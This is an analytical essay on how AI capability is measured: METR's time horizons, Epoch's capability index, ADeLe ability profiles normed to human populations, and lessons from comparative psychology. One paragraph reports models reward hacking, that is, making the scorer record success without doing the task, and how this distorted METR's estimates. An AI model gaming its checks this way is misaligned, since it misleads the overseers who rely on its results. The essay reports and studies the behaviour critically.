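| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The doubling time depends heavily on where the series starts. METR estimates it at 196.5 days for the series starting in 2019, 130.8 days for the one starting in 2023 and 88.6 days for the one starting in 2024. For the 2019 series, METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year at the slowest rate and about 17-fold at the fastest. A working month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours, is about five doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. Those doublings would take 2.7 years at the slowest rate and 1.2 years at the fastest.

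Changing the tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023, from 165 days to 131, although the old and new suites share most of their tasks. The estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for recent models rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it regards the change as a natural result of updating a suite without rigid rules for choosing tasks.

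On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical technique that stops a fitted curve from following a few results too closely. METR said the correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, so the later figures in the table may be somewhat too high. It then put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at about 12 hours. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a value of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

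### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model mostly completes and others that it mostly fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could set an upper limit on the estimate. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for this model ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model was clearly better than its predecessors, but it was unclear whether the improvement was small or enormous.

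Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those and estimated the other 26. Earlier models had a similar problem at shorter task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the original suite between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models' horizons lay in 2025. The fitted curve also uses shorter and longer tasks, so the horizon estimates didn't depend on those 14 alone, but a few unsuitable tasks in that range could change the estimates considerably.

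Cheating makes the top of the scale even less certain. Models sometimes get the scoring program to record a success without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches the runs for signs of this, and human reviewers decide which ones to score again. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings, which would take over a year even at the fastest of METR's three rates.

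It isn't obvious which way of scoring is right. Someone who wants the work done should count a cheat as a failure. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, and then scoring it as a failure understates its capability. The choice mattered so much for GPT-5.6 Sol because a few long tasks determined where its curve crossed 50%.

Some commentators said that Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's chart. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replies that this is true only at the 50% level, and that the task suite still has plenty of room to measure success at 80% or 95%. He is right that METR could go on measuring an 80% horizon for longer, since it falls on shorter tasks, of which the suite has more. But if the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, this would add only about 2.3 doublings, or roughly seven months at the fastest rate.

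METR has since extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports on public models' ability to help with AI research and development, and warns in the rest of its title that this ability is getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, describes some of the additions. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to METR's estimates, and others call for judgment. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

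The long tasks may restore METR's upper limit, but METR would still depend on estimated human times, because hiring several experts for a month each to time a task is expensive.

### What an hour of human time is worth

Although minutes form a ratio scale, a model with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable, and successive doublings aren't necessarily equal gains. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes a straight-line relation between human time and difficulty for AIs, but they allowed the relation to curve. They found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. They conclude that raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to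 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60 minutes, so much of the increase fell within this flat stretch. Part of that seventeen-fold gain may therefore have required little improvement in capability. A straight line on METR's chart shows that the horizon grew at a steady rate, but not necessarily that capability did.

Mistakes in timing people affect the trend less than the horizons. If everyone METR hired had worked at half the proper speed, every task would look twice as long and every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) made this kind of change to METR's data, and doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another moved the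 horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR doesn't do when it times a task, raised the horizons by 28–47%. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would look shorter than if the people who did the easy ones had done them.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* is harsher, arguing that the tasks are contrived, that the people timed were a tiny, biased sample of the researchers' own peers, and that the results show almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge-workers. The choice of people matters a great deal if we take a one-hour horizon to mean "what a person does in an hour", since contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers on some of METR's internal tasks. It matters much less when comparing o3 with GPT-4. Witkin's objection to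 the tasks is harder to answer, because a model could improve quickly on tidy, automatically marked work and slowly on everything else. Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, though performance on the messier half of their tasks improved at a similar rate.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of tasks in its own research work that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. A rough calculation can turn these into time horizons by treating the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and drawing a curve like METR's through them.

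| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 54 minutes | about 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because two points are very few to fit a curve to and the 80% figures lie well outside the range OpenAI reported. Still, the example shows that the measured rate of improvement can depend on the success rate chosen, even though the two horizons rose together in METR's own data.

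Both horizons are also far shorter than METR's chart would suggest for 2026. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal data with METR-style horizons that he projects from newer models' scores on Epoch AI's index. At 80% success, the projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Because these longer horizons are projections rather than METR's measurements, the comparison tests Naam's extrapolation more than METR's chart. But METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a reported horizon is incomplete unless the kind of work is specified.

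Even for a named kind of work, the human time used to calculate the horizon describes the task, not how intelligent or capable a person is. A model with an eight-hour horizon isn't necessarily as capable as the person who took eight hours. The professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks from the two suites of longer work. To compare a person with a model, a researcher would have to give both the same time limit and count how often each succeeds.

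### How Epoch AI compares models that took different tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index pools scores from 41 benchmarks and estimates how hard each one is from how well models do on it, without using human time. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It adapts an item response model, a statistical model that gives the chance of success from a test-taker's ability and an item's difficulty. Exam boards use such models to compare students who took different exams. METR uses a similar formula but sets each task's difficulty in advance from the time humans take to complete it.

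In Epoch's version, a whole benchmark takes the place of a single exam question:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the model's capability, which becomes its index value.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%.
- α_b (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability.
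- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns log-odds back into a proportion.

Epoch has only the scores, so it uses a program to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. An example with three imaginary models shows how this can link two that were never given the same test.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 73% | not tested |
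| Middle model | 88% | 27% |
| New model | not tested | 50% |

If both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty is 0, the old model's score of 73% means log-odds of 1, so its capability is 1. The middle model's 88% means log-odds of 2, so its capability is 2. It scored 27% on the hard benchmark, which means log-odds of −1, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 3. The new model scored 50% there, so its capability is also 3. That is two units higher than the old model's capability, although the new model's raw score is 23 percentage points lower.

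This whole comparison depends on the middle model. Suppose it should have scored 50% on the hard benchmark but lost marks because it wrote its answers in the wrong format. The benchmark's difficulty would then really be 2, and so would the new model's capability, the same as the middle model's. The real index has many overlapping results, so a single faulty one does less harm. But comparisons between models released years apart still depend on a series of intermediate models and benchmarks, because hardly anyone runs a 2023 model on a benchmark designed for 2026.

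The formula also assumes that one number can predict how a model does on every benchmark in the pool. A model that is very good at mathematics but very poor with pictures gets a number somewhere in between.

### What a point on the index is worth

Many different scales fit the same benchmark scores. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore assigns fixed values to two anchor models, as the Celsius scale does to the freezing and boiling points of water. If the old and new models in the example were the anchors, at 130 and 150, the middle model would be at 140.

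On Epoch's scale, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra led with 167 in September 2026. The leading score rose by 16.5 points in the first 21 months and by 24.7 in the next 21. Astra's score is 33% higher than GPT-4's, but that percentage isn't meaningful because, as with temperatures in Celsius, it depends on the scale's anchors.

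Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number", and publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts it into an expected score. If two benchmarks both had a difficulty of 150 but had slopes of 0.1 and 0.3, GPT-5 would be expected to score 50% on each, and Astra 85% on the first and 99% on the second. On an easy benchmark where GPT-5 was already close to full marks, Astra's 17-point lead on the index would barely raise its expected score above GPT-5's.

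On any one benchmark, ten points on the index always change the log-odds by the same amount, so the index has equal steps in that sense. But this equality depends on the choice of curve. Another S-shaped curve could keep the models in the same order while stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. He accepts that a model with a higher benchmark score is probably better, but he doubts that the scores can show how much better it is, or whether progress is speeding up.

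People already use the index this way. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the index, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR took this to suggest about two years of historical progress in one. The interval covers statistical error but not the doubt about the scale. The real speed-up would be smaller if a recent point represents a smaller gain in capability than an earlier one, and greater if it represents a larger gain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also drew on other evidence, but outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that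 METR found most informative.

Epoch's index and METR's horizon both showed faster progress from 2024. Lewis suspects that the same measurement artefact may affect both, since people build benchmarks with current models in mind. If developers and benchmark designers both turned to automatically marked reasoning and coding problems at that time, both measures would rise faster even if progress in other abilities didn't speed up.

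### Whether people have a place on the index

When Epoch launched the index, it included no human results, and no value on the scale corresponded to human-level AI, according to a reply in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In principle, a person can be placed on the index in the same way as a model, by taking some of the benchmarks. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added human baselines to the original scale because a score such as 2.54 is hard to interpret on its own. The Lab's researchers warn that the human data are sparse and that nobody has collected them consistently across levels of difficulty.

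More data would not solve every problem, because the benchmarks' difficulties are estimated from models' scores, and a person might find the "hard" benchmark easy. Suppose she scores 50% on the easy benchmark in the earlier example and 73% on the hard one. The first score implies a capability of 0, and the second implies 4. A fit to both would put her near 2, close to the middle model, even though that model did well on the easy benchmark and badly on the hard one. Her place in the ranking would therefore be a poor guide to what she can do.

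*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into four scales and places several groups of people on them. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, models have passed every group, though this may reflect how much they can recall more than their ability to do science. On agentic tasks, where a model carries out many steps by itself, the best models were reaching the level of a skilled generalist in the summer of 2026. On fluid intelligence, models have probably passed average people but not experts. However, four of the ten runs of the analysis settled on a second solution, which moved the human groups slightly and shifted the dates at which models overtake people by anywhere from a few months to years. Since models lead experts on one scale and trail them on another, whether models or experts rank higher on a single index would depend on how many benchmarks of each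 kind it pooled.

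## Ability profiles scaled to the human population

An ability profile gives each ability its own score, so nobody has to decide how many mathematics and picture benchmarks should go into one total. The thinking behind it predates today's language models. *AI Evaluation* (2014) treats tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs, meaning qualities that researchers infer from behaviour. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses a high-jumper to illustrate the difference between a success rate and an ability. If we know that she can clear two metres and no more, we can predict that she will fail at three metres, but knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts doesn't help, because most of those bars may have been low.

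To measure human and artificial abilities on a common scale, researchers have to find out how much of each ability a test question requires and what a given level means in human terms. A method called ADeLe does the first. Romero and colleagues, several of whom worked on ADeLe, have attempted the second.

### Rating the questions instead of the test-takers

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics for rating test questions. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds. Five cover kinds of knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday customs. Each rubric describes levels from 0, where the question doesn't need the ability, to 5 and above, with three sample questions per level. A false-belief test might be level 4 for understanding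 minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The last two rubrics cover factors that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality measures how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, where a model could have memorised it. Volume grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Longer tasks give more chances for error, so someone who gets 95% of simple sums right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, even though the tenth sum is no more demanding than the first. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

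The researchers collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Rating every question on all 18 scales required 289,944 ratings, so they used GPT-4o. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the agreed levels at between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the scale. This shows that the model applies the rubrics much as people do, though Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true level to check either set of ratings against.

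Fifteen language models then answered the questions. To score a model on one ability, the researchers keep only the questions that demand no other ability at a higher level, plot the model's success rate at each level, and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability score is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scores 4.3 for natural-science knowledge.

That model correctly answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 questions used to draw the curve. If an examiner added hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions, the model's score would drop below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change. Adding other models to the comparison doesn't change a model's ability either, though it can change the model's value on Epoch AI's index. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a later summary for general readers, uses the method to explain conflicting reports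 about whether models can reason. One model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another simply because the second is far more demanding.

The 15 profiles differ in their relative strengths as well as their overall level. Knowledge scores depend mostly on model size. Models that write out intermediate steps do better at logic and mathematics. More surprisingly, they also do better at understanding minds, although only about 300 questions tested this ability.

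### How well the ratings predict success

Suppose a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system is two levels short on the second ability, so it should fail despite its surplus on the third.

Zhou and colleagues tested prediction with a more flexible method than this subtraction. For each language model, they trained a classifier, a program that learned from the model's record which combinations of the 19 ratings went with right answers. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that, given a random question the model got right and a random one it got wrong, the classifier rates the first as more likely to be answered correctly. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. For comparison, they also trained a classifier on numerical codes for the words in each question and fine-tuned a language model on the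 full text.

| What was new to the classifier | Demand ratings | Word codes | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

These averages give more weight to the more accurate models. The ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar material, but their performance declined less as the material became less familiar. For o1, the most accurate model tested, the figure on new benchmarks was only 0.71, which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of very hard questions. On familiar tasks, the 2025 paper gives AUROCs of 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama-3.1-405B. Microsoft reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for models like these, but an AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of predictions were right.

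This is good evidence that the ratings capture something general about what makes questions hard for language models. It is weaker evidence for the profiles, because the classifiers used the ratings and the model's past answers, not the 18 ability scores. No people took the test, so it also doesn't show that the same ratings would predict which questions a person gets right.

### From a level to a share of humanity

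ADeLe's levels have only a loose human meaning. As a rule of thumb, each one stands for questions that about a tenth as many people could answer as at the level below. Romero and colleagues want to replace this with a measured quantity:

L = −log_B(p)

- p is the share of the world's population that would solve the item under exam conditions.
- B is the base, the number of times rarer success becomes with each level.
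- L is the item's level.

An item that everyone solves is at level 0. An item that 2% solve is at level 1.7 with base 10, because one person in 50 succeeds and 10 to the power 1.7 is about 50. The same item is at level 2.8 with base 4. A model with an ability of 1.7 on the base-10 scale has an even chance of solving an item that one person in 50 could solve.

Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues start from five sets of results.

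| Source | Who took it | Text-only items |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 in reading, maths and science |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 in dozens of countries | 300 in maths and science |
| ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests | Mostly students; in the original sample, three-quarters lived in the US | 25 |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 British adults, aged 40–69 when recruited | 13 |
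| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

Language models then estimate, from these groups' results, how the whole world would do. In one PISA item, pupils use a formula relating the length of a man's steps to the number he takes per minute to work out how fast he walks. Of the pupils who took it, 19% succeeded. The language model is given the item, a description of the pupils and the 19%, and must estimate what percentage of people picked at random worldwide in 2025 would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and so on. Five models answered such prompts in up to 27 wordings.

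No one knows the right answers, so the researchers checked the method on a related problem. They gave the models one subgroup's success rate, such as that of women or of one country's pupils, and asked them to estimate the rate for everyone in the dataset. This is easier than predicting for people outside the subgroup, because the dataset includes the subgroup.

| | Average error, in percentage points | Correlation with the true rates | Error if the subgroup's own rate is simply copied | Correlation if copied |
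|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0–4.3 | 0.92–0.98 | 6.8 | 0.95 |
| PISA | 8.7–11.2 | 0.76–0.83 | not given | not given |
| TIMSS | 12.1–16.4 | 0.53–0.71 | 12.9 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the language models clearly improved on copying. On TIMSS, copying ordered the items better than any of the five models did, and only two models had a smaller average error than copying. Results were worst for a cluster of countries that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, where the correlation was about 0.02, compared with 0.59 for a cluster of mainly Western and English-speaking countries. Romero and colleagues think better data and calibration could close the gap, and they regard the pattern as a first measure of "cultural distance". But most people live outside the countries where the method did well, so the gap is a serious problem for a norm meant to represent everyone.

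The models' estimates for the world population also disagree. Across 57 TIMSS comparisons, DeepSeek's estimates differed from the pupils' actual rates by 9 points on average, while those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45. If the models judged the same items, DeepSeek's estimates must differ from each of the other models' by at least 34 points on average.

An error of a few percentage points matters most for hard items. Estimating that 53% of people succeed when the true share is 50% barely changes the base-10 level, but estimating 5% when the true share is 2% lowers it from 1.7 to 1.3. Most claims that machines outperform experts concern hard items.

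### A different base for each ability

Romero and colleagues find the base for an ability by taking the items where that ability is the highest-rated demand (or ties for highest), averaging their estimated difficulty at each ADeLe level, and fitting a straight line to the averages. If each level adds 0.5 to the base-10 logarithmic difficulty, success becomes about 3.2 (10^0.5) times rarer with each level, so the base is about 3.2.

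| Ability or demand | Base | Share of those who succeed at one level who would succeed at the next |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32.0 | 3% |
| Attention and scanning | 17.2 | 6% |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 15% |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 20% |
| Forming concepts and abstractions | 3.2 | 32% |
| Atypicality | 3.0 | 33% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 57% |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 63% |
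| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 79% |

Going from level 1 to level 5 makes success about a million times rarer on the volume scale but only about seven times rarer on the comprehension scale. A model that scores 4 on both scales before the correction would therefore rank very differently among people on each, even though it may look equally good at both.

Some of these bases are unreliable. The line for atypicality explains only 12% of the variation in the averages it was fitted to. For understanding other minds, the line slopes the wrong way, so questions with higher ratings appear easier, probably because there were too few of them.

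Romero and colleagues report that, once the scales are comparable, current AI compares more favorably with people in knowledge than in the other abilities. This is plausible, since language models are trained on far more text than anyone could read. But the paper has no table of the model scores supporting this finding, so readers can't see how large the difference is or which models show it.

### Language models as raters, norm-setters and test-takers

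In this approach, language models rate the questions, estimate the human norms and then take the test. Prunty and colleagues raise the concern that this is circular. Their partial answer is that the model rating the questions only applies a rubric that contains human experts' judgement, and that researchers can check its ratings against people's.

That is a reasonable defence of the ratings, but it doesn't cover the norms. No human expert knows what share of the world could solve the walking-speed problem, and the checks on subgroups gave mixed results. A language model's estimates might also reflect what is hard for the model rather than what is hard for people. Romero and colleagues come close to mixing up the two themselves. The success rates they were fitting are supposed to be people's, but they explain the steep scale for volume by saying that long inputs are a barrier for a transformer,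 the type of network behind most language models.

The circularity can also lead to underestimates of machines' abilities. If a model overestimates how many people know some fact, the question gets too low a level, and any model that answers it correctly gets too little credit. Testing more people, especially adults in countries missing from the existing data, would show which errors occur.

### Abilities as a definition of AGI

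*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, also starts from separate abilities but combines them into a single score. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each ability is worth 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

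GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten parts and better on seven, so its total is higher under any positive weights. But the size of its lead and its distance from 100% depend on the weights. GPT-5 had full marks on two parts and zero on another. Its total of 57% would fall to 52% if the part with zero counted double, and rise to 64% if the two parts with full marks did. The equal weights are meant to reward breadth, but the theory does not require them.

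*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory, which psychologists developed with no thought of certifying machines, from the later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests and when to declare a pass. It argues that the people who made those decisions should disclose them. It also objects that evidence from human test-takers can't establish measurement invariance, meaning that the adapted tests measure the same thing in a machine as in a person.

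ADeLe is less tied to human psychology. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trace their list of abilities to research on animals and AI as well as people. They left out working memory and processing speed because they think these are not very informative about machines. They still wanted abilities that people could understand, and they concede that every such list reflects a culture. A machine could have a useful ability that no psychologist has had reason to name, and the profile would leave it out.

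Relying on text narrows the profile further. ADeLe leaves out hearing, vision and navigation, and Romero and colleagues discard every item that needs a picture. A biologist would get no credit for skill with a microscope. Zhou and colleagues encourage other researchers to extend the rubrics to these abilities, but at present a "human-level" profile would mean human level at answering written questions.

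### Matching a profile to a job

Prunty and colleagues use profiles to judge which workplace tasks suit an AI system. They began with their own list of 18 abilities, including working memory and social understanding, and had two language models rate about 19,500 benchmark questions on how much they required each ability. The models' ratings didn't agree for two abilities, so the researchers dropped those. They merged the other 16 into eight groups because questions that required one ability often required others too, which made it hard to tell which one a system lacked. They profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees to divide 100 points among the abilities that mattered most for each of their main activities.

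They don't assume that level 4 in working memory is as much ability, in any absolute sense, as level 4 in understanding other minds. They also don't claim that a level corresponds to a fixed share of the population, though a rough idea of such shares guided them in writing the rubrics. But they still have to combine the abilities, because an employer wants one answer about suitability. They use a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them.

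This avoids part of the problem. Suppose system A scores 2 for memory and 8 for social understanding, system B scores 5 and 4, and both abilities have equal weight.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary average, with memory in units a tenth the size | 14.0 | 27.0 |
| Geometric mean | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Geometric mean, with memory in units a tenth the size | 12.6 | 14.1 |
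| Geometric mean, with the social scores squared | 11.3 | 8.9 |

Changing the unit for memory reverses the order under the ordinary average but not under the geometric mean. So the method can rank systems for a job without a common unit for memory and social understanding, but only if the spacing between levels is known. If each step on the social scale were twice as large as the researchers had assumed, the social scores would be squared and A would come out ahead. Prunty and colleagues set the same spacing for every ability, while the bases Romero and colleagues found for a different set of rubrics ranged from 1.3 to 32.

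The researchers describe the results as a way to choose which systems to try, not as a forecast of success. A system with a high score is relatively strong in the abilities the job needs, but it might still be too weak to do the job. The same questions could in principle give people profiles on the same scales, so an employee and a machine could be compared directly. So far, the researchers have profiled only AI systems.

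### What a population share can't measure

Even with perfect data on everybody alive, an item's level would measure how few people can solve it, not how much ability it takes. The fastest sprinter in the world is one person in about eight billion, which is level 9.9 with base 10. A speed that half the population can reach is level 0.3. The sprinter's level is 33 times as high, but the sprinter is perhaps twice as fast as an ordinary adult. Twice the level therefore doesn't mean twice the ability, although Romero and colleagues call their levels a ratio scale. The levels do have a natural zero, the item that everyone solves, but it doesn't mark an absence of ability.

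Rarity can also come from lack of exposure. If only 800 people know the name of a village baker, a question about it is at level 7, even though the villagers find it trivial. A model trained on the local newspaper might answer it too. ADeLe would at least record this as a demand on knowledge rather than reasoning, which is a good argument for keeping the two separate. But a machine's high score in knowledge is less impressive than it looks, because exposure alone can raise it.

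The scale changes with the population too. If better schooling raised the share of people who can solve an item from 2% to 4%, the item's level would fall from 1.7 to 1.4 even though the item hadn't changed. Romero and colleagues point out that the world population includes babies and people with dementia, so a machine can reach "human level" on their scale more easily than it could match educated, healthy adults. They argue that the choice of reference population matters little, just as a unit of length based on the average human foot could be used to measure anything. Once the scale exists, anyone can place professors or fifteen-year-olds on it and compare a machine with them instead.

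The reply works for fixing a unit, provided everyone keeps using the shares from one agreed year. But a foot can measure a mountain because lengths add up, and nothing similar extends a scale of population shares beyond the people in it. With base 10, the highest finite level is about 9.9, for an item that only one living person can solve. If nobody can solve an item, its share is zero and the formula gives it an infinite level, so the scale can't distinguish a problem just beyond the best mathematician from one far beyond everyone. Researchers could write rubrics for higher levels, as Zhou and colleagues propose to do, but no human results would anchor those levels.

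## Whether a score belongs to the system or to its setting

A profile that puts a model at level 4 for logical reasoning is useful only if the level stays about the same when someone else runs the model with different software and instructions. Barack and Jaegle doubt it will, so they attribute abilities to an agent-in-context.

Both sides accept that scores change with the setting, but they should expect different effects on rankings. If ability belongs to the agent alone, the better of two agents should usually stay ahead through reasonable changes of setting, whereas if it belongs to the agent together with its setting, the order should often reverse.

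Two pairs of imaginary agents show the difference.

| | Score in setting 1 | Score in setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40 | 70 |
| Agent B | 50 | 80 |
| Agent C | 40 | 80 |
| Agent D | 70 | 50 |

Statisticians measure variation by the squared distances of scores from their average. For A and B, the setting accounts for 90% of the variation and the choice of agent for 10%, yet B does better in both settings. For C and D, the setting accounts for 10% and the choice of agent for none. The other 90% comes from how well each agent suits each setting, which statisticians call an interaction. Which of the two agents is better therefore depends on the setting. Barack and Jaegle's conclusion requires reversals of this kind, like the one they imagined between the toolmakers Fred and George.

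### Rats, goldfish and contextual variables

Comparative psychologists, who study how species differ in behaviour, faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that none had shown a difference in intelligence among vertebrates other than humans. If a rat solves a task and a goldfish doesn't, the goldfish may be less intelligent, or it may be less hungry, see the signals poorly, or find the required movement awkward.

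The psychologist M. E. Bitterman had called such factors "contextual variables". Experimenters can't equalise them, because it makes no sense to ask whether a goldfish and a rat are equally hungry. Macphail therefore recommended assuming, as a null hypothesis until evidence overturns it, that all non-human vertebrates have the same intellect. He made an exception for humans because they have language.

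Bitterman's remedy was systematic variation. To find out whether hunger explains a failure, the experimenter tests the failing species at many levels of hunger. If that species fails at every level, while the other succeeds over a wide range, hunger is probably not the reason. The experimenter then does the same for the type of reward, the apparatus and so on, until a difference in intellect is the only plausible explanation left. This takes a long time, and Macphail notes that researchers rarely did it.

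Bitterman's main example is an experiment on disappointment. Rats that had run down an alley for 256 food pellets slowed sharply when the reward fell to 16, and ran more slowly than rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish that had swum for 40 worms didn't slow when the reward fell to four. He inferred that rats form expectations and fish don't.

Macphail objected that rats don't always react this way either. When a weak sugar solution replaces a strong one, rats show the effect if they have to press a bar for the solution, but not if they run down a runway for it. Bitterman also later found that goldfish can learn to associate two stimuli, which he had thought was beyond them. Macphail concluded that some feature of the tests could easily be hiding the effect in goldfish.

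Bitterman replied, in a commentary on the article, that experimenters had tried pellets, worms and liquid food and had measured several responses, but no competent experiment on goldfish had found the effect. Toads and turtles gave results like the goldfish's, while monkeys, chimpanzees and two species of marsupial reacted like the rats. The results divide by ancestry, which would be an odd coincidence if the details of the tests explained the difference. Systematic variation is supposed to produce this kind of evidence. Macphail conceded that the repeated failures were a problem for his explanation, but still thought that fish might have trouble telling one reward from another.

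### Objections to the null hypothesis

Another commentator, the physiologist Horace Barlow, pointed out that without an agreed scale of intelligence, Macphail couldn't say that species are equally intelligent, only that nobody had demonstrated a difference. The psychologist Donald Dewsbury doubted that any problem is neutral between species. Rodents do much worse than primates when the problem uses pictures, but come far closer to them when it uses smells.

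A third critic, Thomas, tried to avoid comparing species' settings. In *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, he proposed giving each species easier and harder tasks in a single setting that suits it. He gave rats 300 problems in which they had to choose the odd object out, with five attempts at each. The rats did better than chance on the second attempt but never on the first. Their second attempts were evidence that they could see or smell the objects, wanted the food and were able to make the choice. Thomas concluded that they quickly learned which particular object was rewarded but had no concept of oddness.

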